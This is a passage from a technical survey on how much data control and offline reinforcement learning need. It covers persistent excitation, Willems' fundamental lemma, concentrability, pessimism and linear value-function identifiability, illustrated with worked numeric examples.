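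Suppose the true cart has (a, b) = (0.8, 1), but the controller's estimate is (0.907, 1.213). The controller applies the gain −0.5, which is optimal for its estimate, and predicts that each state will be 0.3 times the last. The true cart does exactly this, so there is no prediction error and the controller never corrects its estimate, although the best gain for the true cart is −0.462.

Polderman compared two sets of estimates. The first contains all estimates whose optimal gain is also optimal for the true system. The second contains all estimates that correctly predict the system's behavior under their own optimal gain, as in the example, so more data collected with that gain would not correct them. Each set usually contains infinitely many wrong estimates, but in continuous time only the true system belongs to both. The same holds in discrete time whenever the true A is invertible, as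 almost all matrices are. In these cases, an adaptive controller that settles on the optimal gain and stops making prediction errors must have identified the system.

Pole placement, which gives the controlled system chosen eigenvalues, does not have this problem. If an estimate correctly predicts how the system behaves under the controller, and the predicted behavior has the chosen eigenvalues, the real behavior has them too. Polderman's *Adaptive Exponential Stabilization of a First Order Continuous-time System* gives an adaptive algorithm of this kind. In the long run the system behaves as if the designer had known its parameters, even though the algorithm may never identify them.

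### Inputs that guarantee a rich log

An engineer who can run one experiment, instead of relying on an existing log, may want to choose inputs in advance that will identify the system whatever A and B are. The fundamental lemma that Jan Willems and colleagues published in 2005 describes such inputs for controllable systems, in which suitable inputs can move the state anywhere.

The lemma uses a version of persistent excitation defined for a finite sequence, so the condition does not have to hold in every future window. Each run of k consecutive inputs forms a column of a Hankel matrix, and the sequence is persistently exciting of order k if this matrix has full row rank. For a single input, the sequence (1, 0, 1) has order 2, because its runs (1, 0) and (0, 1) are linearly independent. The constant sequence (1, 1, 1) has only order 1.

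An input of order n + 1 guarantees that the recorded states and inputs have rank n + m, from any initial state. More generally, order n + L guarantees that the L-step stretches in the log span every L-step trajectory the system can produce. A controller can then predict and plan by combining recorded stretches, without computing A and B. The experiment must contain at least (n + L)(m + 1) − 1 inputs.

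A lower order is sometimes enough. Suppose the cart with (a, b) = (0.8, 1) receives the constant input 1. If it starts at 0, it moves to 1 and then to 1.8, and these records identify both parameters. If it starts at 5, the next state is 0.8 × 5 + 1 = 5, so it stays there and every record is the same, which isn't enough to identify both parameters.

*A New Perspective on Willems' Fundamental Lemma* (Shakouri, van Waarde and Camlibel, 2025) proves that every input below the required order carries this risk, by constructing a controllable system and an initial state that together produce deficient data. So an input is guaranteed to work on every controllable system if and only if it has order n + L. Almost every controllable system with a single input has an initial state that produces deficient data, like the cart's 5. *Data-Driven Control in Infinite-Dimensional Spaces* (2026) proves a corresponding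 necessity result for systems whose state has infinitely many dimensions.

*A note on input signal generators* (Yang and Lee, 2026) shows that the bad initial states are rare for almost all systems with one input and one output. It considers inputs that a small linear system could generate, a class that includes sums of sine waves and almost all random sequences. For these systems, a generator of dimension L is enough from all but a negligible set of initial states if the experiment is long enough, whereas the fundamental lemma would require order n + L. To recover the full input-output behavior of a system with n known states, the usual design takes 4n + 1 samples and the paper's design takes 3n + 1, or 31 instead of 41 when n = 10.

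The two results are compatible because one covers every initial state and the other covers almost every one. With noisy measurements, however, starting near a bad state is nearly as harmful as starting at one. For example, a cart that starts at 4.9 moves to 4.92. The records (4.9, 1) and (4.92, 1) have full rank, but the smallest eigenvalue of their Gram matrix is about 0.000008, so even slight noise would make the estimate unreliable. Similarly, scaling all the inputs down by a factor of 1,000 makes the experiment gentler and leaves their order unchanged, but makes their effects harder to detect.

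### Collecting only what the task needs

An engineer who chooses inputs as the experiment runs needs fewer samples than one who fixes them in advance. At each step, the engineer can choose an input that makes the new record linearly independent of the earlier ones, so the data reach rank n + m in n + m steps. Wang, Baldi and van Waarde (2025) use this method in *Bridging Model Reference Adaptive Control and Data Informativity* but stop as soon as the data are sufficient for the task.

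In model reference control, the task is to make an unknown system behave like a chosen reference model. Earlier excitation conditions for this task, including those used in concurrent learning, have been proved unnecessary in general. If suitable controller gains exist, data that determine them are guaranteed to identify the system only when the reference model has as many inputs as the system and each has an independent effect. Otherwise, several controllers may produce the same behavior, and the learner does not need to know everything that distinguishes them.

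Noise-free simulations modeled a highly maneuverable aircraft with three states and four control inputs. A fixed input sequence guaranteed to identify any controllable system of this size would need at least 19 samples, and identification with inputs chosen step by step would need 7. The adaptive controller had enough data for its task after 5 samples. In four runs it settled on four different sets of gains, and each made the aircraft match the reference model almost exactly.

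The data requirement also depends on what the controller can measure. The stabilization theorem assumes that it can measure the full state. Van Waarde and colleagues show that if the controller can measure only some outputs, even stabilization requires data that identify the system, provided the recorded inputs are linearly independent. The cart's single record would then not be enough, even if the log included the state.

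## How does coverage in offline reinforcement learning compare with excitation?

A log can be enough to stabilize a linear system if it spans the states and inputs that one particular controller will produce. Offline reinforcement learning also distinguishes the data needed for one policy from the data needed for all policies. Because outcomes in this setting are usually random, coverage depends on both whether and how often the log contains each situation. Concentrability, the main measure of coverage, is directly linked to the smallest eigenvalue of the Gram matrix.

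### How often a policy meets each situation

The occupancy measure of a policy π gives each state-action pair a discounted visiting frequency:

d^π(s, a) = (1 − γ) Σₜ γᵗ P(sₜ = s, aₜ = a)

The sum starts at t = 0, and the factor 1 − γ makes the frequencies add up to 1. A policy's value is its average reward under these frequencies, divided by 1 − γ. For example, if the delivery cart starts with a full battery and alternates fast trips with recharging, then with γ = 0.9 its occupancy is 0.526 for fast driving and 0.474 for recharging. Its average reward is 0.526 × 1.8 = 0.947, and dividing by 0.1 gives the value of about 9.5 found earlier.

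Let μ(s, a) be the share of the log's records that contain the pair (s, a). The concentrability of π is

C_π = max over (s, a) of d^π(s, a) / μ(s, a)

where 0/0 counts as 0. Suppose 94% of the records show slow driving, 3% fast driving and 3% recharging. A policy that always drives slowly has a concentrability of 1/0.94, or 1.06, and the alternating policy has 0.526/0.03, or 17.5. If the log contained no fast trips, the second figure would be infinite.

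This ratio matters because a learner can only keep its errors small on average over the log. The Bellman error of a candidate value function at a state-action pair is the difference between the two sides of the Bellman equation there. Jiang and Xie show that the error in the estimated value of π equals the average Bellman error under d^π, divided by 1 − γ. If ξ is the Bellman error, then

E[ξ²] under d^π ≤ C_π × E[ξ²] under μ

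because no pair has more than C_π times its weight in the log. For the alternating policy, a root-mean-square Bellman error of 0.01 on the log could become 0.042 under the policy's own occupancy, and the value estimate could be off by 0.42.

### Covering every policy

The early theory required good coverage of all policies at once. Munos and Szepesvári (2008), in *Finite-Time Bounds for Fitted Value Iteration*, studied an algorithm that computes Bellman backups at sampled states, fits a function to the results and repeats. Each fit introduces an error, and later rounds carry it to other states under whichever policy looks best at the time. Nobody knows those policies in advance, so the analysis allows for every possible sequence of them. It defines c(m) as the largest ratio, over all sequences of m policies and all states, between the probability of being in a state after m steps and that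 state's probability under the sampling distribution. The coefficient

C = (1 − γ)² Σₘ m γ^(m−1) c(m)

is a weighted average of these ratios, since the weights add up to 1. If the fitted functions can approximate every backup to within some error, the final policy's loss is at most that error times C^(1/p) times 2γ/(1 − γ)², plus a sampling error that shrinks with more data. Here p is the exponent used to measure the fitting error. For γ = 0.9, the last factor alone is 180.

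Munos and Szepesvári assumed a simulator that could try every action in each sampled state, so their coefficient compares only states. A fixed log must also contain the actions, so *The Role of Coverage in Online Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Foster and colleagues, 2022) defines all-policy concentrability as the largest ratio over all policies, time steps and state-action pairs.

Random dynamics make this kind of coverage easier. In a simpler version of the condition, Munos and Szepesvári require that the probability of any action leading to a given state be at most a constant times the probability of sampling that state. This constant is smaller when transitions are noisier. Noise similarly helps excitation. In the linear systems that Tsiamis and colleagues analyze, noise that enters every component of the state excites all state directions by itself.

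The environment also limits how well any log can cover all policies. Xie and colleagues call the lowest achievable all-policy concentrability the coverability of the problem. It never exceeds the number of state-action pairs, and it can be far lower, for instance in a video game whose many screen images come from a few underlying states. It can also be very large, as in Jiang and Xie's example of a tree in which every sequence of actions leads to a different place. With two actions and 20 steps, there are over a million paths, so for any log, some path has a concentrability of at least a million. A log of one good path could still cover that path well.

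### How pessimism removes the need to cover everything

A learner that picks the policy with the highest estimated value needs broad coverage because a rarely recorded action can look good by luck. Suppose there is one state and three actions, each with a random reward between 0 and 1, and the actions appear in 1,000 records with frequencies 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01.

| Action | Records | True mean | Recorded mean | Penalty | Lower bound |
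|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 900 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| Second | 90 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.16 | 0.54 |
| Third | 10 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.49 | 0.31 |

The third action has the highest recorded mean and the lowest true mean. A learner that relies on the recorded means chooses it and loses 0.30 per trial compared with the second action.

Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues (2021) prove in *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* that this failure can persist even when most records contain the best action. For any log of at least 500 records, there is a problem in which about 91% of the records contain the best action and the learner still loses almost 0.3 on average.

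Pessimism corrects for this by subtracting a penalty that is larger for actions with fewer records. The penalty in the table is

b(a) = √( log(2A/δ) / (2N(a)) )

where A is the number of actions, N(a) is the number of records of action a, and δ is the accepted probability of failure, here 0.05. With probability at least 95%, every recorded mean r̂(a) is within b(a) of the true mean r(a). The learner then chooses the action â with the highest lower bound r̂(a) − b(a), which is the second action.

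The guarantee follows in three steps. First, r(â) is at least r̂(â) − b(â), because the penalty is large enough to cover the error. Second, this lower bound is at least r̂(a) − b(a) for any other action a, because the learner chose the highest one. Third, r̂(a) is at least r(a) − b(a). Together these give

r(â) ≥ r(a) − 2b(a) for every action a

The right-hand side contains only the penalty of the action used for comparison. The bound therefore guarantees that the learner does nearly as well as any well-recorded action, however badly the log covers the others. In this example, the learner can fall short of the first action by at most 0.10 and of the second by at most 0.33. For the third action the limit is 0.98, which is almost no guarantee. If the third action's true mean were 0.80, the pessimistic learner would still choose the second and lose 0.10 per trial on average.

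In a problem with many states, Rashidinejad and colleagues subtract the penalty inside each Bellman backup:

Q(s, a) ← r̂(s, a) − b(s, a) + γ Σ P̂(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

Here P̂ contains the transition frequencies in the log, and V(s′) is the highest Q-value in the next state. Because V already includes penalties, an action with many records also gets a low value if it leads to states where every action has few records. The learned policy falls short of a comparison policy, which need not be optimal, by at most twice the discounted sum of the penalties along the comparison policy's path, plus a small error from stopping after finitely many rounds.

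Copying the most common action is simpler, and it can work better in a problem with one state. If the best action makes up more than half of the log, the expected loss from copying falls exponentially with the number of records. But the learner has to know that the most common action is the best one. In the table, the most common action is the first, which is 0.20 worse than the second. With several states, the best action can be in the minority in some states even if it is common overall, and copying then keeps losing reward no matter how long the log is.

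### How many records pessimism needs

The penalties also determine the number of records required. Let C\* be the concentrability of an optimal policy that takes one fixed action in each of S states. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, values can be as large as 1/(1 − γ), so the penalty for a pair with n records is about 1/(1 − γ) × 1/√n. The log contains each pair that the policy visits with a frequency of at least d\*(s, a)/C\*, where d\* is the policy's occupancy. In a batch of m records, the average penalty under d\* is therefore at most about

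1/(1 − γ) × √(C\*/m) × Σ √d\*(s, a) ≤ 1/(1 − γ) × √(SC\*/m)

The last step is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, applied to the S pairs that the policy can visit. Adding up the penalties over time multiplies this by another 1/(1 − γ). Rashidinejad and colleagues use a fresh batch of data in each of roughly 1/(1 − γ) rounds, so m is about (1 − γ)N when the log has N records. Without constants and logarithmic factors, the result is their bound:

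expected loss ≤ √( SC\* / ((1 − γ)⁵ N) )

They also prove a lower bound for the worst case. No method can guarantee an expected loss below a constant multiple of

S / ((1 − γ)² N) + √( S(C\* − 1) / ((1 − γ)³ N) )

When C\* is well above 1, the two bounds scale the same way with the number of states and C\* but differ in the horizon factor. For the same accuracy, the algorithm's guarantee requires 1/(1 − γ)² times as many records as the lower bound, which is 100 times as many for γ = 0.9 and 10,000 times as many for γ = 0.99. When C\* = 1, the log contains only the optimal policy's behavior, and the second term of the lower bound disappears. Ten times as much data can then reduce the loss by a factor of ten instead of about three.

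Li, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Sample Complexity of Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning*, closed the horizon gap. Their algorithm reuses all the records in every round, and its penalty depends on how much the value of the next state varies in the data. To bring the loss below ε, it needs about

N = SC\* / ((1 − γ)³ ε²)

records, and they prove a lower bound that grows in the same way. The agreement concerns growth rates only. The explicit constant in their sufficient condition is about 3 million, while the one in the lower bound is 1/25,088. We can conclude that going from γ = 0.9 to γ = 0.99 multiplies the requirement by 1,000, but not how many patient records a hospital would need.

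Li and colleagues also point out that this number can be far smaller than the S²A entries of the transition model, where A is again the number of actions. With 1,000 states and 10 actions, the model has 10 million entries. A log can therefore contain enough data to learn a good policy but much too little to estimate the model reliably, just as a log can contain enough data to design a stabilizing controller but not enough to identify the system.

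They also tighten the coverage measure by clipping d\*(s, a) at 1/S in the ratio. Suppose an optimal policy spends half its time on one of 100 states, and the corresponding pair makes up only 2% of the log. The ordinary ratio for this pair is 25, but the clipped ratio is 0.01/0.02, or 0.5. A pair that the policy visits often needs enough records for a good estimate, but its share of the log doesn't have to match how often the policy visits it.

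### From log frequencies to the Gram matrix

Excitation conditions apply to regressors, so we need a regressor for each state-action pair. The simplest choice is an indicator feature φ(s, a), a vector with one entry per pair that has a 1 in its own position and 0 everywhere else. Multiplying this vector by its own transpose gives a matrix with a single 1 on the diagonal. Averaged over the log, the Gram matrix is

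Σ_D = E[φφᵀ] = diag( μ(s, a) )

Its eigenvalues are the log frequencies, and its smallest eigenvalue λ is the frequency of the rarest pair. Since no occupancy can exceed 1,

C_π = max d^π(s, a) / μ(s, a) ≤ 1/λ for every policy π

A positive smallest eigenvalue therefore guarantees coverage of all policies, and its inverse bounds their concentrability.

In the three-action example, the Gram matrix has 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01 on its diagonal, so the uniform bound on concentrability is 1/0.01, or 100. A policy that always takes the third action has a concentrability of 100, but one that always takes the second has about 11, and one that always takes the first has about 1.1. An engineer who looked only at the smallest eigenvalue would judge the log by the third action, even when evaluating a policy that never takes it.

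Now suppose the third action is missing and the first makes up 91% of the log. The Gram matrix's smallest eigenvalue is 0, so the uniform bound is infinite and the rank condition for a history stack fails. But the figures for the first two policies are still 1.1 and 11, so a learner can choose between them as reliably as before, though it can't tell whether the third action would have been better.

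In problems with several states, the inverse eigenvalue can overstate even the all-policy requirement. The cart's rarest pairs each have a frequency of 0.03, which gives a bound of 33. No policy reaches that bound, because the cart has to recharge after each fast trip. The true maximum is 17.5, which comes from the alternating policy. The bound also gets worse as the problem grows, since the frequencies add up to 1. Jiang and Xie note that the smallest frequency can be at most 1 divided by the number of pairs, whereas the concentrability of a single policy need not grow with that number.

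Maximizing the smallest eigenvalue also leads to a different selection of data, in which a history stack with 30 places holds ten records of each action. This balance would speed up an adaptive controller's convergence in the direction of the third action, but it would not make that action's estimated reward more accurate, because the estimate would still depend on the same ten noisy trials.

### When features reach beyond the log

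Indicator features treat every pair as unrelated to the others. Features such as speed and energy use allow a learner to generalize, and coverage then depends on directions instead of individual pairs. Suppose the reward is φᵀw, and let φ̄ be the target policy's mean feature vector, averaged over its occupancy. Its average reward is φ̄ᵀw. With N records and independent noise of variance σ², the least-squares estimate of this average has variance

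(σ²/N) × φ̄ᵀ Σ_D⁻¹ φ̄

The factor φ̄ᵀ Σ_D⁻¹ φ̄ measures how well the log covers the one direction that matters for this policy. For a policy that always takes the second of the three actions, the factor is again 1/0.09. Jiang and Xie show that the same expression can replace C_π in the error bound for value functions that are linear in the features, provided the candidate class is Bellman complete, meaning that a Bellman backup of any candidate is also in the class.

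The following figures come from the cart's four records in the speed-and-energy example. The last column leaves out the climb, so energy use is always twice speed.

| Behavior to evaluate | Mean (speed, energy) | All four records | Three flat records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat road at speed 3 | (3, 6) | 2.6 | 1.9 |
| Flat road at speed 5 | (5, 10) | 7.1 | 5.4 |
| Climbing at speed 1 | (1, 4) | 4.0 | Infinite |
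| Coasting downhill at speed 3 | (3, 0) | 46 | Infinite |

The log contains no driving at speed 5 and no coasting, so the concentrability of both is infinite. With all four records, their directional figures are finite because the features span both directions. The three flat records are enough for speed 5 even though their Gram matrix has no inverse, because we can use the pseudoinverse as long as the target vector lies in the span of the recorded ones. This extrapolation depends on the linear model. If coasting wears out the brakes and brake wear affects the reward, the figure of 46 no longer bounds the error.

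Here too, the smallest eigenvalue gives a much more pessimistic bound. The average Gram matrix for the four records has a smallest eigenvalue of about 0.16. The general bound is the squared length of φ̄ divided by this eigenvalue. For the flat road at speed 3, it is about 278, more than 100 times the directional figure.

Because the formula uses the mean feature vector, a log can determine a policy's average reward without determining the reward in any situation the policy visits. Suppose a cart divides its time equally between situations with features (1, 3) and (1, 1). The mean is (1, 2), which the flat records cover. The weights (3, −1) score the two situations 0 and 2, and the weights (1, 0) score both 1, so the average is 1 either way. A learner with only the flat records could predict this average but not which situation is better.

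Jiang and Xie use a stricter measure for accurate values in individual situations. It is the largest ratio of uᵀΣ_π u to uᵀΣ_D u over all directions u, where Σ_π is the policy's Gram matrix and Σ_D is the log's. For the alternating cart, this ratio is infinite in the direction (2, −1).

### Time windows, targets and what the log can show

Persistent excitation requires information in every time window, while concentrability ignores the order of the records. The ten trials of the third action could all come at the beginning of the log or be spread out, one in every hundred records, and each policy would have the same concentrability either way. With windows of 100 records, only the spread-out arrangement satisfies the window condition. The difference matters if the environment changes, because overall frequencies don't show whether all the records of an action are out of date.

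Statistical work on control connects excitation to coverage. Tsiamis and colleagues describe a condition on blocks of k steps. For every direction v, the tthe probability that (φᵀv)² exceeds a set threshold, given everything that happened before the block and averaged over the block, must be at least some p > 0. They show that the smallest eigenvalue of the summed Gram matrix then grows at least in proportion to time with high probability after enough steps, so its value divided by the number of steps stays above a positive constant. For indicator features, the uniform bound 1/λ on concentrability therefore stays finite as the log grows.

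The summed matrix also depends on the amount of data, unlike the concentrability coefficient. An action with a frequency of 0.01 appears ten times in a log of 1,000 records and 10,000 times in a log of a million. The coefficient is 100 in both cases, and the number of records enters the error bound separately.

Control theory can also measure errors direction by direction. Tsiamis and colleagues describe confidence ellipsoids, regions around the estimate that are narrow in well-excited directions and wide in poorly excited ones. A learner can use the data to compute the Gram matrix, its smallest eigenvalue, and everything in the ellipsoids except the noise level.

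The concentrability of a policy is harder to obtain. In the three-action problem, it is the inverse of an action's frequency, but with several states, the occupancy d^π and the mean feature vector φ̄ both depend on the unknown transitions. Jiang and Xie point out that this rules out an obvious form of pessimism, in which the learner subtracts an error bound containing C_π from each policy's estimated value.

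They describe a method that doesn't use C_π. For each policy, the learner keeps every candidate value function whose estimated Bellman error on the log is small enough to be explained by chance. The lowest value among these candidates is the policy's lower bound, and the learner chooses the policy with the highest one. If the log covers a policy well, all its remaining candidates give similar values and the lower bound is close to the truth. If it covers the policy badly, some candidate is likely to give it a low value. C_π appears only in the proof, which shows that the learner can compete with any well-covered policy without having to know which policies those are. (Checking a particular log for coverage is a separate problem.)

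The guarantee also requires the class of candidate functions to include the true value function of every policy under consideration and to satisfy Bellman completeness for the comparison policy. Better coverage can't make up for a class that fails these conditions.

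## Why can data that excite every feature leave a value function undetermined?

A full-rank Gram matrix identifies the weights of a linear reward when the log contains measured rewards, because each record supplies an equation φᵀw = r in the known features φ. The same does not hold for a value function, even one that is linear in the features, Q(s, a) = φ(s, a)ᵀθ, because no record contains a value. A record contains a reward and a next state, and the Bellman equation relates them to θ:

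φᵀθ = r + γ φ′ᵀθ

Here φ′ is the feature vector of the next state and the action that the target policy would take there, averaged over random outcomes. Collecting the terms in θ gives

(φ − γφ′)ᵀθ = r

The vector that multiplies the unknown weights is now φ − γφ′. The features φ can span every direction while these differences do not.

### One feature and one missing state

Suppose there are two states and no choice of action. State 1 has the feature γ and leads to state 2 with reward 0. State 2 has the feature 1 and returns to itself with an unknown reward r₂ at each step. The value of state 2 is r₂/(1 − γ), and the value of state 1 is γ times that. Each state's value is its feature times θ = r₂/(1 − γ), so the linear model is exact for any r₂.

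The log contains only transitions out of state 1. Its Gram matrix is the single number γ², or 0.81 when γ = 0.9. If the feature multiplied a reward weight, one exact record would determine that weight. Here each record gives the equation

γθ = 0 + γ × 1 × θ

which every θ satisfies. If state 2 pays 1 per step, state 1 is worth 9, and if state 2 costs 1 per step, state 1 is worth −9, but the log is the same in both cases. More records from state 1 would not help, whereas one exact record from state 2 would settle the question. Perdomo, Bartlett and colleagues (2022), in *A Complete Characterization of Linear Estimators for Offline Policy Evaluation*, present this example and credit it to Amortila, Jiang and Xie.

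Concentrability detects the problem, because a system that starts in state 1 has 90% of its occupancy in state 2, where the log has no data. The directional measure of coverage, φ̄ᵀΣ⁻¹φ̄, misses it. The mean feature is 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.99, so the measure equals 0.99²/0.81, or about 1.2, which indicates excellent coverage.

That measure is valid only under Bellman completeness, which this example violates. The Bellman backup of a candidate θ is γθ in state 1 and r₂ + γθ in state 2. For the backup to be a multiple of the feature, its value in state 2 must be 1/γ times its value in state 1, so r₂ + γθ = θ. Only the true θ satisfies this equation, so the backup of any other candidate falls outside the class, even though the class contains the true value function.

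### Which matrix has to be invertible

Least-squares temporal-difference learning, or LSTD, is a standard way to estimate θ. It multiplies the Bellman equation by φ and averages over the log:

Aθ = b, where A = E[φφᵀ] − γE[φφ′ᵀ] and b = E[φr]

The first term of A is the feature covariance Σ, the Gram matrix averaged over the log. The second is γ times Σ_cr, the cross-covariance between the current and next features. In the two-state example, Σ = γ² and Σ_cr = γ × 1, so A = γ² − γ² = 0. b is also 0, so the equation becomes 0 × θ = 0.

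Ordinary least squares would multiply by the difference φ − γφ′ instead of φ. But each record in a log contains one random next state, not the average, so the observed difference is noisy and regressing on it gives a biased answer. *A Unifying View of Coverage in Linear Off-Policy Evaluation* (Amortila, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2026) explains LSTD as an instrumental-variable method. The current features φ are uncorrelated with the noise in the next state, so multiplying by them averages the noise away.

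If A is invertible, θ = A⁻¹b is the only solution. If it is not, some nonzero vector v has Av = 0, and θ + v fits the averaged equation as well as θ does. When γ = 0, A equals Σ, and the condition reduces to the ordinary rank condition for a linear reward. Otherwise, a full-rank Σ lets us write

A = Σ(I − γΣ⁻¹Σ_cr)

so A is singular exactly when γΣ⁻¹Σ_cr has an eigenvalue of 1. Σ⁻¹Σ_cr describes the best linear prediction of the next features from the current ones. An eigenvalue of 1 therefore means that some combination of features is predicted to grow by a factor of 1/γ per step, which cancels the discount. The feature in the example grows from γ to 1, which is exactly this factor.

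Perdomo and colleagues prove that if the true value function is linear in the features and both Σ and A are invertible, LSTD converges to it as the log grows. Conversely, they prove that whenever Σ is invertible but A is not, another problem has the same states, transitions, Σ, Σ_cr and b, but different rewards and a different value function. Any method that uses only these averages gives the same answer for both problems, so it must be wrong about at least one.

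Fitted Q-iteration, which repeatedly regresses r + γφ′ᵀθ on φ using its latest estimate of θ, needs more than invertibility to converge. Each round multiplies the error by γΣ⁻¹Σ_cr, so all the eigenvalues of this matrix must have magnitude below 1. Suppose the two states have features 1 and 2, 90% of the records start in state 1, and γ = 0.9. The multiplier is then 1.98/1.3, or about 1.52, so an initial error grows about 4,500-fold in 20 rounds. LSTD still finds the solution because it solves the equation directly, which only requires A to be nonzero, and here A = −0.68.

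Some methods can succeed even when A is not invertible. In another example from Perdomo and colleagues, the features are 1 and 2/γ, and the log contains both states. With γ = 0.9, the Bellman equation is −θ = r₁ in state 1 and 0.222θ = r₂ in state 2, so either state's average reward determines θ. But LSTD weights the equations by their features and adds them up. If about 33% of the records come from state 1, the θ terms cancel in that sum, so A is zero. A learner that ignores the features and estimates each state's reward separately still gets the right values. In the original example, no method could succeed because the difference φ − γφ′ was zero in every record.

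When Σ is invertible, either Bellman completeness or low distribution shift guarantees that A is too. Low distribution shift requires the Gram matrix of the next features to be at most C times that of the logged features, for some C < 1/γ². Data collected under the target policy's long-run distribution satisfy this with C = 1. The two-state example just fails it, because the next feature's Gram matrix is 1 and the logged one is γ², so C can be no smaller than 1/γ².

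### How much coverage the value function needs

An invertible A can still be close to singular. Its smallest singular value seems an obvious measure of this, but Amortila and colleagues point out that it changes when someone merely rescales the features. Multiplying every feature by 10 multiplies A by 100 without adding any information. It also ignores where the target policy starts, though only some directions of θ may affect that policy's value. They propose a measure called feature-dynamics coverage:

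C_φ = (1 − γ)² φ₀ᵀ A⁻¹ Σ A⁻ᵀ φ₀

where φ₀ is the mean feature vector at the start. If values are at most V_max, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the error in the policy's estimated value is at most of order

V_max/(1 − γ) × √( C_φ log(1/δ) / n )

plus terms that shrink faster as the number of records n grows.

The formula is easier to interpret as a simulation that starts from φ₀, repeatedly applies the best linear prediction of the next features, and takes the discounted average of the results. If this average converges to a vector μ_φ, then C_φ = μ_φᵀΣ⁻¹μ_φ. This is the directional measure φ̄ᵀΣ⁻¹φ̄ with the policy's real mean features replaced by predicted ones. Under Bellman completeness the predictions are exact, so the two measures agree. With one indicator feature per state-action pair, C_φ becomes the sum of d^π(s, a)²/μ(s, a). This is less strict than concentrability because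 it averages the ratios d^π(s, a)/μ(s, a) instead of taking the largest.

The following figures come from adding records of state 2 to the two-state log, with γ = 0.9.

| Share of records from state 2 | Gram matrix | A | Feature-dynamics coverage | Concentrability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.810 | 0 | Infinite | Infinite |
| 1% | 0.812 | 0.001 | 6,576 | 90 |
| 10% | 0.829 | 0.010 | 67 | 9 |
| 50% | 0.905 | 0.050 | 2.9 | 1.8 |

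The Gram matrix hardly changes, although the log goes from useless to excellent. In the second row, C_φ is far larger than the concentrability because LSTD pools all the records, so noise in the rewards of state 1 enters the estimate even though the records from that state contain no information about θ. A learner that treated the states separately would have a figure of about 81.

### Errors that multiply at every step

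In the two-state example, even unlimited data from state 1 are useless. *What are the Statistical Limits of Offline RL with Linear Function Approximation?* (Wang, Foster and Kakade, 2020) constructs a problem in which unlimited data would give the right answer but any realistic amount fails. Every policy's value function is linear in the features, and the features are as well conditioned as possible. If feature vectors have d entries and length at most 1, the smallest eigenvalue of the average Gram matrix cannot exceed 1/d, and here it equals 1/d at every step. Even so, estimating a policy's value to within a constant error can take on the order of (d/2)^H records, where H is the number of steps.

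Each step has m = d/2 ordinary states and one special state. From an ordinary state, one action leads to the special state at the next step, and the other leads to the corresponding ordinary state at that step. A special state always leads to the next special state. The log contains every ordinary state with both actions, equally often, but no special states. Each logged state-action pair has its own feature.

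The special state's feature vector is the sum of the m ordinary features for the first action, divided by √m. It has length 1 and lies in the span of the logged features. Because the m ordinary states have equal values under that action, linearity gives the special state √m times the value of each. An ordinary state that leads to the next special state has the same value as that special state, so values grow by a factor of √m at every step backwards from the end.

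The ordinary states give no reward until the last step, when each gives a reward of 1 or −1 with mean r₀. The special state at the start has value r₀ × m^(H/2), which is 0 if r₀ = 0 and 1 if r₀ = m^(−H/2). The learner must tell these two cases apart from the last-step rewards alone, which takes about m^H records. With d = 20 and H = 10, it must detect a mean reward of 0.00001, which takes on the order of 10 billion records.

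One exact record of a reward in a special state would separate the two cases. Without such records, the learner has to extrapolate, and each extrapolation multiplies the previous error. The same difficulty affects the choice of a policy when the learner can either take a fixed reward of 0.5 or enter this problem, because it needs to know which is worth more.

*Infinite-Horizon Offline Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Chen, Scherrer and Bartlett, 2021) connects this result to the two-state example. It studies discounted problems with dγ² > 1, where the smallest eigenvalue is q/d, with q between γ² and 1. At q = γ², even infinite data can leave the value function undetermined, as in the two-state example. Better-conditioned features, with q above γ², make the problem solvable, but the number of records required can still grow exponentially with d, even at the best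 possible value, q = 1.

Low distribution shift also makes learning possible. Wang and colleagues show that the error bound for a least-squares method contains the product of the shift factors C over all steps. In their hard problem each factor is at least d/2, so the product grows exponentially with H. If the product is moderate, the method works with a reasonable number of records. Learning is also possible when completeness holds for the target policy and the smallest eigenvalue is not too small. The number of records needed then grows only polynomially with d and H.

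### When a log covers too much

Learning can fail even with good concentrability, so the absence of the special states from the log of Wang and colleagues is not the only possible cause of failure. Chen and Jiang conjectured in 2019 that good concentrability for all policies would not be enough if the learner knew only that its class contained the optimal value function. Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues proved the conjecture in *Offline Reinforcement Learning: Fundamental Barriers for Value Function Approximation* (2021). Their problem has two actions, two candidate value functions and a concentrability of at most 16 for every policy. One of the two candidates is the true value function of every policy. Yet any learner needs at least a constant times S^(1/3) records, where S is the number of states and can be arbitrarily large.

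Only the first action matters. Action 1 leads to a state with a known reward. Action 2 leads at random to one of a hidden subset of intermediate states, which the paper calls planted. A planted state leads to state X, which pays 1 forever, with probability α, and otherwise to state Y, which pays nothing. The remaining intermediate states are unreachable. They lead to state Z with probability β and otherwise to Y. The reward in Z is α/β, which gives planted and unplanted states the same value. The problem comes in two versions:

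| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Planted share of intermediate states | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| α, chance that a planted state leads to X | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| β, chance that an unplanted state leads to Z | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| Shares of intermediate records ending in X, Y, Z | 1/8, 1/2, 3/8 | 1/8, 1/2, 3/8 |
| Reward in Z | 1/3 | 1 |
| Value of action 1, in units of γ²/(1 − γ) | 3/8 | 3/8 |
| Value of action 2, in the same units | 1/4 | 1/2 |

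Action 1 is better in version 1 and action 2 is better in version 2. The log draws uniformly from all intermediate states, planted and unplanted, so the same shares end in X, Y and Z in both versions. The log contains no records of the reward in Z, and concentrability doesn't require any, because no policy can reach Z. To tell the versions apart, the learner must work out which intermediate states are planted. When there are far more states than records, it can't work this out because it rarely sees the same state twice.

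The problem would be easy if the log left out the unreachable states, because the share of intermediate records ending in X would then be α. Foster and colleagues call this difficulty over-coverage. It also occurs in a second construction, where the log comes from a mixture of policies, so every recorded state is reachable, but some are much more common in the log than under the relevant policy. The number of records required is then either polynomial in the number of states or exponential in the concentrability or the effective horizon 1/(1 − γ).

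Several added assumptions restore learning:

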